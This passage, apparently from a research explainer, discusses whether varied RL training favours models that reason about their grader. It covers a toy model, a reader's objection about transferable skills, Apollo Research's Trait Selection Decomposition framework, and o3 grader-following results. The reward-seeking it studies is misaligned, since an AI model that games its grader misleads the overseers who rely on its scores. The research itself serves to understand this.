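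The result depends on this reasoning helping on average and transferring at least as well as the specific skills. The toy model also assumes that skill gained in attempts without reasoning about the grader does not carry over to attempts with it, which the post calls unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training would favour any broadly useful skill, including the ones developers want.

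Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the wider question of why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. The researchers tested it on language models.

The o3 results do not test the toy model's prediction about varied training, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same compute on different numbers of environments and measure how strongly each copy follows the grader.
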